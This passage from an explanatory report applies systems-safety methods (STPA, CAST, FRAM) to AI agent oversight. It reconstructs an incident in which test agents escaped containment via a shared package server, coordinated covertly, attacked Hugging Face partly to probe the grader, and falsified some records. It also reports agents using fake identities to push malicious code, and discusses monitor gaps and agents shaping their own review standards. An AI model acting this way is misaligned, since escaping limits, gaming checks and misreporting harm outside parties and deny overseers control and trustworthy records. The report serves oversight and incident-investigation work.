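| Evaluation | Limits on ability that the control structure relies on | Test whether the agent can change auditors' verdicts on code they would otherwise reject |
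| Emergency procedure | Ways in which an emergency command could be unsafe | Prepare for a shutdown that comes too late, and for one that nobody needed |
| Safety case | Loss scenarios against which to check the argument | Ask whether the case accounts for commercial pressure to keep the agent running |

The order of work affects which abilities a company tests. A company that begins with a list of dangerous abilities might test whether a model can persuade voters, but not whether it can persuade the one employee who reviews its code. If the company maps the control structure first, it can see that the second test matters because a safeguard depends on that employee's judgement.

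Information also flows the other way. The people who oversee the agent update their process models using evaluation results, emergency procedures supply control actions for the diagram, and incident reports can confirm or refute a loss scenario. Mylius adds that if a company shared its scenarios with the government, officials could use them to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident. US cybersecurity officials have already issued guidance for agents, described in Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*, that advises organisations to apply STPA to planned and running systems and CAST to security incidents.

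### A safety case built from an STPA chain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. It starts from a claim such as "the company can safely use this agent for internal research" and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence that someone can inspect.

Mylius proposes a pattern in which each stage of STPA supplies one layer of the argument. His delayed-shutdown scenario would produce the following chain, with the requirement and evidence added here for illustration.

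1. **Top claim:** The agent is safe to use for internal research.
2. **Loss to prevent:** The company loses intellectual property without authorisation.
3. **Hazard to prevent:** The agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders.
4. **Control action:** The team running the safeguards shuts down the deployment.
5. **Unsafe control action:** The team delays the shutdown after the agent tries to send data out.
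6. **Loss scenario:** Research managers press the team to let a high-priority project finish.
7. **Requirement:** The person on duty may shut down the deployment without anyone's approval.
8. **Evidence:** A signed delegation of authority, and timed records of drills in which a research manager objected.

The chain supports one small claim, that commercial pressure will not delay a shutdown. A reviewer who disputes this claim can point to a particular line in the chain, for instance by objecting that every drill took place in a quiet week. If the company later reorganises and the person on duty starts reporting to the research managers, the chain also shows which claim needs new evidence.

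It does not establish that the company has prevented the hazard. Even a prompt shutdown can come after the file has been sent, so the safety case also needs a branch showing that the network blocks unapproved transfers. Showing that the loss is prevented requires an argument for every hazard that leads to it, covering every unsafe control action and scenario behind that hazard. STPA makes the search for these systematic but cannot prove that the list of scenarios is complete. Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of an existing safety case as well as to build a new one.

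Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases because it is so hard to secure a model and rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Mylius acknowledges this doubt but replies that the loss scenarios would still improve a less ambitious risk assessment. There is also a risk of empty paperwork. Mylius refers to the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A scenario that leads to no requirement, test or change is a sign of the same problem.

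### Public disclosure and security

Regulators, auditors and the public need information to judge whether a company's safeguards work, but some of it would also help an attacker. A list of sandbox exceptions shows where an agent can get out, and a description of a monitor's coverage shows which activity is unmonitored. At the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the operator also keeps the gaps in monitoring secret from the model it monitors. Publishing those gaps would make this difficult, because an agent could find the report online or a later model could learn from it in training.

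Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two tiers. The public would receive aggregate or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party, would receive the full operational data in confidence. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly recommends confidential technical reports alongside public summaries. It proposes that every report record the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how the company detected and contained the event, and the conditions for resuming, so that officials in different countries could compare cases.

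SB 53 already separates public from confidential information to some extent. The frameworks are public, while incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But those reports and summaries contain what the company chose to write, without the logs or measurements an official would need to check it.

Aggregate figures can also hide the most important cases. Suppose a company reports that its monitors cover 99.9% of a million sessions. The other 1,000 sessions might be scattered at random, or they might all come from one team running the company's most capable agent on an unusual setup. Only someone with the full data can tell, so the proposal works only if the auditor is competent, independent and able to act on what it finds.

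Critics already question the first two conditions. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. Established firms know how to investigate a break-in, but few have much experience with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A regulator could reasonably require both kinds of expertise, and could choose the auditor itself so that the company cannot replace one it finds too critical.

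An auditor's ability to act depends on its confidentiality agreement with the company. If an auditor discovers that nobody monitors the riskiest agents but may tell only the company, the regulator's process model stays the same. The agreement should therefore let the auditor alert the regulator to a serious danger without the company's permission, and the regulator must have some power to act on the alert. California's emergency office could forward such an alert, while the European Commission could open an evaluation of the AI model.

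Much of what Carlucci and colleagues found missing does not need to be confidential. An attacker gains little from learning which officer can pause a model, who maintains the list of permitted commands, or which team reports incidents to the state. Companies can publish these roles without naming the people who hold them. They can also disclose which role is responsible for closing gaps in monitoring while withholding the location of those gaps, which they have good reason to keep confidential. Mylius likewise asks developers to state in their frameworks which hazard analysis method they use.

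## Investigating an agent incident with CAST

Investigators can use CAST, the counterpart of STPA for past events, to find out why existing controls did not prevent an accident. Leveson explains the method in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a paper on accident research, lists CAST among four systems methods that researchers have used widely since the turn of the century.

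A CAST investigation has five parts:

1. *Gather the facts.* As in STPA, investigators set the system boundary and identify the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints. They list the events without judging anyone, and write down the questions each event raises.
2. *Model the control structure.* They draw the controllers, control actions and feedback that existed at the time, which may differ from those in the official procedures.
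3. *Examine each controller.* Starting at the bottom, they establish what each controller was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why its actions made sense to it.
4. *Find flaws in the structure as a whole.* These include poor communication between teams, a weak safety culture, and changes whose risks nobody reassessed.
5. *Recommend changes.* They give each change an owner and plan how to check that it works.

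CAST investigators look for failures, but also for influences such as time pressure and unclear responsibilities, which make accidents more likely without always producing one. Investigators looking for a root cause can miss these influences because they follow the chain of events backwards until something seems to explain the accident, often a broken part or a person's mistake. A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, uses smoking as an example. Some people with lung cancer never smoked, so smoking would not count as a cause under a strict chain of cause and effect, even though it makes lung cancer more likely.

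They also leave blame to courts and employers, because people who fear punishment reveal less. Leveson warns against phrases such as "failed to" and "should have", which judge a decision by an outcome nobody knew at the time. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. That may be accurate, but a CAST investigator would ask who saw each sign, what else it could have meant, and what that person had the authority to do.

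### The facts of the Hugging Face incident

The following example applies CAST to the Hugging Face incident, based on published accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal server (the "package server").

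According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, powered the rest.

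The loss was that outsiders gained access to Hugging Face's confidential data and control of some of its systems. The hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test environment. OpenAI therefore had to keep the agents inside that environment and, if any got out, to detect and stop them before they did harm.

| Date | Event | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Whom did the team tell? |
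| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | What would have justified stopping it? |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to the package server, and they rebuild it | What did they think they had fixed? |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Who approved this, and on what evidence? |
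| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | What would have alerted a person? |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July | How could Hugging Face have reached whoever ran the agents? |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts it as a customer | What would have led OpenAI to check its own tests? |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads responders to the connection | Why did the connection take a week to emerge? |

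### The controllers and what they assumed

The next table lists the main controllers. Some of the assumptions are inferences from what people did, so an investigator would need to confirm them in interviews.

| Controller | What it could do | What it assumed | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test | Run commands and install software | A grader would check how they had reached their answers | How OpenAI actually scored them |
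| Designers of the test environment | Set network limits and provide shared services | Agents without a direct connection could neither get out nor confer | How agents were using the package server |
| On-call responders | Investigate alerts, advise on stopping a run, take a service offline | The activity on 27 June did not require a stop | Automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning |
| Leaders of incident response | Direct the response to a compromise | The July repairs had dealt with the problem | The significance of the agents' communication |
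| Hugging Face's security team | Cut off access and replace stolen credentials | An unknown party was attacking | Who was running the agents |

Someone at OpenAI clearly had the authority to interrupt the tests, because responders took the package server offline on 5 July. But no single command stopped everything. Responders ended the active ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI first reported on 23 July that all work with that family of research models had been shut down. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

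Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was under way. Yet many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but does not know which. A CAST investigator would have to identify that process, because the shutdown may have slowed the attack more than any decision by the agents' overseers.

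Hugging Face controlled its own platform but not OpenAI's tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew an AI agent system had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but did not know which model powered it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

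Safeguards at other AI companies also hindered the investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an openly available model on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Each company held only part of the evidence until 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials OpenAI had found and learned that the name of one of its servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

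### Why the decisions made sense

The designers provided the package server because agents needed software, and an internal server seemed safer than letting them contact public sites. OpenAI says the limits balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. But many agents shared this server, and METR notes that its software was not designed to keep users' activity separate. The server therefore gave the agents a common place to leave messages, even though the designers had restricted each agent's own connection.

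Many of the agents faced a test they could not pass. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for going outside the limits of a task.

The agents also had a false process model. They expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so their false belief that this check existed helped cause the attack. But agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, so better information about the task's limits might not have stopped them.

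The advice on 27 June is harder to explain because OpenAI's report doesn't include the reasoning behind it. After tracing the alert to ExploitGym, responders may have assumed that the hacking activity was a normal part of a hacking test. An investigator would ask them what their instructions said about stopping a run and how many similar alerts had been harmless.

On 5 and 6 July, responders treated the problem as a break-in. They blocked the known weaknesses, rebuilt the server and told the company that makes its software. This was a sensible repair of what looked like the root cause, but agents reached the internet through a different weakness on 8 July. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI says it trained that model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The repair therefore changed the operating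 structure but left the development structure unchanged.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

Different people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem in May, June and July. Responders identified a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance.

OpenAI also acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. A security specialist would ask how the agents got administrator access. An alignment specialist, who studies whether models act as their developers intend, would ask why they sought it and whether they would try again. Someone had to answer both questions before the tests could safely resume.

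The tests also depended heavily on containment. OpenAI had switched off filters that block dangerous cyber activity and had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on coding agents, so little would have quickly revealed an escape. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face about three days later. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, more than eleven days after the escape, so even an immediate decision to stop would have come too late to prevent that first extraction.

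### How OpenAI's changes compare

OpenAI announced its changes in August 2026.

| Flaw | Announced change | How far it addresses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could get out through a shared server | Removing that server, tightening network limits and adding a second, independent layer of isolation | Directly, and containment no longer depends on one barrier |
| Monitoring of reasoning focused on coding agents | Extending it to the training and testing of the most advanced models | Directly, if no tests are left out |
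| Staff had no clear rule for stopping a test | Pausing the activity if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Directly, if an alert reaches someone |
| Stopping all related runs took days | A tool to halt tests by agent or task | Not yet, because OpenAI was still developing it |
| Teams held separate pieces of information | One response procedure that sets triggers, responsible teams and decision rights | Partly, until drills show that it works |
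| Training rewarded agents for exceeding limits | Rewards that discourage this, and thresholds for intervening in training | Partly, because the model may still behave differently in a new setting |
| Many test tasks had no known solution | No check for this in the plan | Not addressed, although OpenAI disabled ExploitGym itself |
| Hugging Face could not identify whoever ran the agents | Decision rights for notifying affected parties | Only for messages from OpenAI, not for reports to it |

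The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had established that it should stop. Under the new rule, the run would have paused unless responders could establish that the alert was false. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and OpenAI also promised to page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. But Diario TI later reported that, outside the training of the most advanced models, alerts reached responders only during office hours.

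The new procedure also covers who approves a restart, which matters because tests resumed on 7 July after an incomplete repair. An investigator should check what evidence the approver must see. A list of repaired weaknesses would not be enough, because OpenAI already had one in July.

### What the evidence cannot settle

Hindsight makes the alert of 27 June look more important than it may have seemed at the time. An investigator would need to see the other alerts from that month, including the harmless ones, to judge the decision fairly. Hindsight also affects OpenAI's replay of the incident with its new monitors, because the company expanded the monitors after the incident and so tested them on a case its staff already understood.

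The evidence about people comes mostly from OpenAI. METR's team of three spent six days at the company and read agents' transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The terms of the review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR therefore provides independent evidence about the agents, but not about why on-call staff let the run continue or why leaders did not know about the message board.

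Investigators can normally interview the pilot or engineer involved in an incident, but METR could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable containment measure, but it prevented investigators from running the model repeatedly to test whether a particular message or instruction had caused a decision. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so a supervised experiment may still be possible.

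Observers described the agents' motives differently, even with the agents' written reasoning available. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work, so most agents apparently had both motives. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

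The transcripts are not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The falsifications METR found were only small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though agents using that model had joined the attack. It warns that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

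### What a near-miss record must contain

A near-miss can reveal the same flaws as an accident, but only if someone preserves the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had such a case in late July, during a cybersecurity exercise. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but under the US agencies' October definition this would probably be a control incident rather than a near-miss.

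The AISI report shows what a CAST investigator needs beyond a description of the bad behaviour.

| What to record | AISI's case | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, including uneventful ones | 43 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used other models | How often each model misbehaved |
| Tools, safeguards and exact instructions | AISI allowed internet access, switched off cyber filters and, in some runs, gave faulty instructions | What the agent could do and what it knew |
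| Staff's assumptions and when they last reviewed them | AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was slow to reconsider it | Why the set-up seemed reasonable |
| Times of the actions, the alert and the stop | The actions took place from 25 to 28 July, and AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July | Whether detection or response was slow |
| Links between runs | Later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left | Whether the runs were independent |
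| What prevented harm | The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened suspicious code in an isolated environment | Whether a planned control worked or someone else happened to help |

Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are less reliable because the runs were linked, and an agent that finds another agent's accounts is more likely to use them. Investigators with a record of only the 19 actions could not calculate these rates or see why they are less reliable.

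The instructions for each run matter too. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. That error does not explain every case, because other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report also lists the lack of explicit limits on internet use among five possible factors. An investigator who has every prompt can compare these explanations.

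AISI responded quickly, but its general security monitoring was not designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI plans to add live monitoring, restrict internet access and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, a check that OpenAI's plan lacks.

An organisation cannot fully investigate every near-miss with CAST. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), guidance for the energy industry, recommends that operators set clear priorities for which incidents and near-misses to investigate. Operators still have to preserve the basic record of every incident and near-miss, because the importance of an event like the alert of 27 June may become clear only later.

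The tester does not control all the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. AISI can keep every transcript and prompt from its own tests, but the training records have to come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

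## How controls weaken through ordinary use

An STPA describes the control structure as it was when the analysts drew it. Six months later, a coding agent may run on a newer model, still hold permissions granted for a single task, and send its work to reviewers who have grown used to approving it. The diagram can become wrong without anyone breaking a rule, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute, whose decision to allow internet access dated from earlier models.

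### Drift under pressure

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) argues that most major accidents happen after a system has gradually migrated towards higher risk. People relax safeguards under pressure to save money or time, and each step seems reasonable at the time.

Her main example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic chemical in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was losing money, and the company had ordered cuts. Staff turned off the chemical's refrigeration unit, most likely to save money. They also raised the high-temperature alarm threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure they were fixed.

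An AI company could weaken two controls together. If engineers let an agent run a wider range of commands, its monitor will probably produce more alerts. The safety team may then raise the alert threshold to keep the workload manageable, even though the agent can now do more damage.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind an analysis

Leveson proposes that organisations watch for drift using leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind the safety design has failed or is close to failing. She derives them from the assumptions of each system, because decades of searching for industry-wide indicators have brought little progress. Collecting more data is not enough. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none helped to predict the accident.

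STPA can supply the assumptions. One assumption behind a coding agent's safeguards might be that a person examines every change before it joins the codebase. Leveson describes several ways to manage an assumption like this:

- A *shaping action* helps keep it true. For example, software could refuse any change that lacks a reviewer's approval.
- A *hedging action* prepares for it to fail, for instance by keeping the previous version of the code ready to restore.
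- A *signpost* is a foreseeable change that calls for a planned response, such as the arrival of a new model.
- *Assumption checking* looks for changes that nobody planned, such as reviewers starting to approve code without reading it.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She distrusts estimates of how likely failure is. Boeing assumed that a battery problem on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. AI companies have even less operating history to base such estimates on.

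For each indicator, the organisation records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. After the Columbia accident, NASA created an independent authority to approve exceptions to technical requirements. If approvals took too long, engineers might start working around the authority, so Leveson suggests rising approval times as an indicator. An AI company could similarly track how long engineers wait for permission to let an agent run an unusual command.

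Some evidence suggests that this approach is practical. Leveson reports that researchers used an extension of STPA to find 43 warning signs at a drinking-water plant, 37 of which were new to the plant's everyday operations. Management and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. This does not show that the signs predict accidents.

### Harm from normal variation

Carlucci and colleagues looked for drift with FRAM, safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variations in work combine to cause harm, even if every control works as designed. *Introduction to FRAM* explains that failures and successes have the same source. For example, reading quickly usually helps a reviewer get more done without causing harm, but it can also let a serious flaw through when the agent's explanation is misleading and the monitor is running late.

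Hollnagel is also the main proponent of Safety-II, an approach that Leveson (2026) contrasts with her own in *Safety-III*. STPA and FRAM can still complement each other. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to find flaws in the control structure as designed, and FRAM to find ways a good design could deteriorate.

The researchers divided the work around a coding agent into six functions. A developer assigns and checks tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests determine what enters the codebase, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. The other two functions provide computing infrastructure and set policies. The researchers then connected functions wherever the output of one affects another. The decision to accept a change depends on four of the other functions, so variations in those four can combine there. The policy function affects all four operational functions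 at once.

From these connections they derived four patterns.

*Correlated control drift* starts in a company's policies. Over weeks and months, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but the same pressures lead them all to weaken control. Three independent checks that each miss one harmful change in ten will together miss one in 1,000. If each check comes to miss three in ten, together they will miss 27 in 1,000, or more if they tend to miss the same changes. A company is less likely to notice this drift if nobody is responsible for the policies as a whole.

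*Model swap discontinuity* is the sudden mismatch between an upgraded model and monitors calibrated to the old one. It could happen if staff get access to a new model before the company has finished testing it. The result is hazard H-4 in the researchers' STPA, in which safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Their constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

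*Codebase saturation* is a feedback loop. The agent writes code and tests, reviewers accept them, and the agent reads them as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgement. If it habitually leaves out a certain security check, the tests may stop requiring that check, and a reviewer comparing new code with old will see nothing unusual. The agent has then influenced the standard people use to judge its work, which is hazard H-7. The researchers propose that the company set aside the affected tests until it can re-establish them from an independent source.

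*Rationale-anchored review* is reviewers' tendency to confirm the purpose stated in the agent's explanation. For example, the agent may wrongly judge a security check redundant and describe its removal as tidying up. Reviewers could counter this tendency by writing down what they think the code does before they read the explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues built these patterns from public documents, using a language model to suggest candidates, and have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in operation. This is a particular weakness for FRAM because its analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, while published documents describe how companies intend the work to be done. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

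### More changes for the same reviewers

Drift in workload is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose reviewers have 60 hours a week to examine 120 agent-written changes, or 30 minutes for each. If the changes triple to 360 and the hours stay the same, reviewers have 10 minutes for each. A person must still approve every change, so the control structure diagram does not change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found similar pressure at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are added to the codebase) per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

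| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

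Pull requests per active developer therefore reached 2.09 times the baseline. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. If reviewers' hours stayed the same, a pull request that used to get 30 minutes of review would have got 15. The company coped mainly by letting software review more of the code. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

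These results fit part of correlated control drift, because the growth in total volume made review thinner. They do not show that reviewers were more lenient towards AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

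Studies of open-source software seem to disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people, but merged faster. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no outside review or comment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human comments per line. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because a larger change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line.

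### What revert rates can and cannot reveal

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo changes already merged into the codebase, did not grow as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts would probably have increased if reviewers had started approving code that visibly broke the product.

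The number of problems can grow even when their rate is flat or falling. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times their earlier level and pull requests per developer were 1.8 times theirs. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests.

Someone also has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before reverting that change. This happens more reliably with a broken payment page than with a weakened test or a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer of these less visible faults, so a steady revert rate could mean either that quality has held up or that detection has worsened.

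The merge rate is even harder to interpret. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. describe as essentially flat, but they caution that the rate means little once review becomes lenient or automated. A more direct test would be to have new reviewers examine a random sample of merged changes without the agent's explanation, and count the serious faults they find.

### Metrics that would show drift

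Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies report operational metrics regularly, which current AI regulation does not generally require. The table below pairs their metrics with assumptions and possible responses. The last row, based on codebase saturation, is an addition to their metrics.

| Metric | Assumption it tests | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written changes per reviewer hour | Reviewers have time to examine each change | Limit how many changes agents can submit |
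| Serious faults in a sample of approved changes | Reviewers catch dangerous code | Require a second reviewer for sensitive code |
| Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Agents do not work unobserved | Pause agents wherever coverage is missing |
| Time from alert to intervention | Overseers can act before harm is irreversible | Slow the agents or hold back their changes |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes | Agents have only the access they need | Make exceptions expire automatically |
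| Changes to alert thresholds and monitoring rules | Monitors are as sensitive as when the company tested them | Repeat the tests before accepting the change |
| Share of security tests that agents wrote | The tests are independent of the agent | Have people write the most important tests |

A metric only helps if someone has to act on it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but neither company has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, development of that work stops until they can. These audits test understanding more directly than counting comments does, but they take up the time of experts who already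 have too little of it.

### When to repeat the analysis

Some changes should prompt analysts to revisit the STPA even if every metric looks normal. Leveson calls these signposts, so the company should specify them in advance.

| Change | Example of a trigger | What to analyse again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, or an evaluation that reveals a new ability | The agent's unsafe control actions, and whether monitors still detect them |
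| Tool | The agent gains a tool, or an existing tool can do more | The list of control actions, and whether enforced limits cover the new ones |
| Permission | A temporary exception becomes permanent | The hazards the agent can now cause, and how to revoke its access |
| Workload | Changes per reviewer hour rise 50% above the level in the original analysis | Whether reviewers and overseers can still keep up |

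Analysts rarely have to start over, because STPA links each scenario to an unsafe control action and a hazard, and they can follow those links from the part that changed. If an agent that could only draft emails gains the ability to send them, the analysts would add "send email" as a control action and look for contexts in which it is unsafe. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, because project managers facing deadlines are tempted to put off a new analysis.

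Gradual changes need a numerical trigger for a new analysis, since no single day seems different enough to justify one. In the earlier example, a trigger set at a 50% rise would prompt a new analysis at 180 changes a week, when reviewers still had 20 minutes for each. The comparison must always be with the original analysis. Growth of 10% a month triples the number of changes within a year, but comparing each month only with the one before would never show a rise of more than 10%.

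## Many agents, changing agents and agents that act against their limits

Analysts can only update an STPA if they can tell who controls whom, which is difficult for some AI systems. Barrett and colleagues' framework covers one human controller overseeing a process that contains AI. They list four kinds of system it does not yet fully address: systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves or their own training, systems with no single controller, and systems in which people and AI share the controller's role. They suggest that practitioners collect a control structure and a table of causes for each common type of system, but they have completed the table for only one type.

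### Two agents and one configuration file

Suppose two agents maintain a web service on a server with 16 GB of memory. A configuration file sets the number of worker programs that handle requests, currently four, and the memory each may use, currently 2 GB. Agent A has to serve more customers. It reads the file, calculates that eight workers would need 16 GB, and raises the number of workers to eight. Agent B has to stop large reports from failing. It reads the file at the same time, calculates that four workers with 4 GB each would need 16 GB, and raises the memory limit to 4 GB.

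| Memory the file allows | B leaves 2 GB per worker | B sets 4 GB per worker |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves four workers | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| A sets eight workers | 16 GB | 32 GB |

The server crashes the next time it is busy. Each agent checked the limit correctly, and a test of either agent alone would have found nothing wrong. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) notes that agents with only a local view of a task can produce conflicting work, and measures how often they overwrite each other's work. According to *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), most failures in multi-agent systems come from specification and coordination rather than the reasoning of individual agents.

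An analyst can record this case in ordinary STPA as "Agent A raises the number of workers when agent B has raised the memory per worker," because the context of an unsafe control action can include what another controller has done. But STPA examines one control action at a time and does little to prompt the analyst to consider the other agent. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that this makes hazardous combinations impossible to find, which overstates the difficulty.

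Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed a quarry where driverless vehicles carry rock and a person can take over any vehicle by remote control. They found 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the fleet system releases a vehicle that no operator has taken over, so it may move with nobody in control. They warn that STPA could still miss cases where two machines have conflicting information about the system's state, or where correct messages lead to a deadlock. The two agents could deadlock if A locks the file while it waits for B's approval, but B has to open the file to approve.

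The harness can provide better protection by accepting one change at a time, checking the whole resulting file, and refusing any version that allows more than 16 GB. This works however many agents edit the file, and none of them needs to know what the others are doing.

### Channels missing from the diagram

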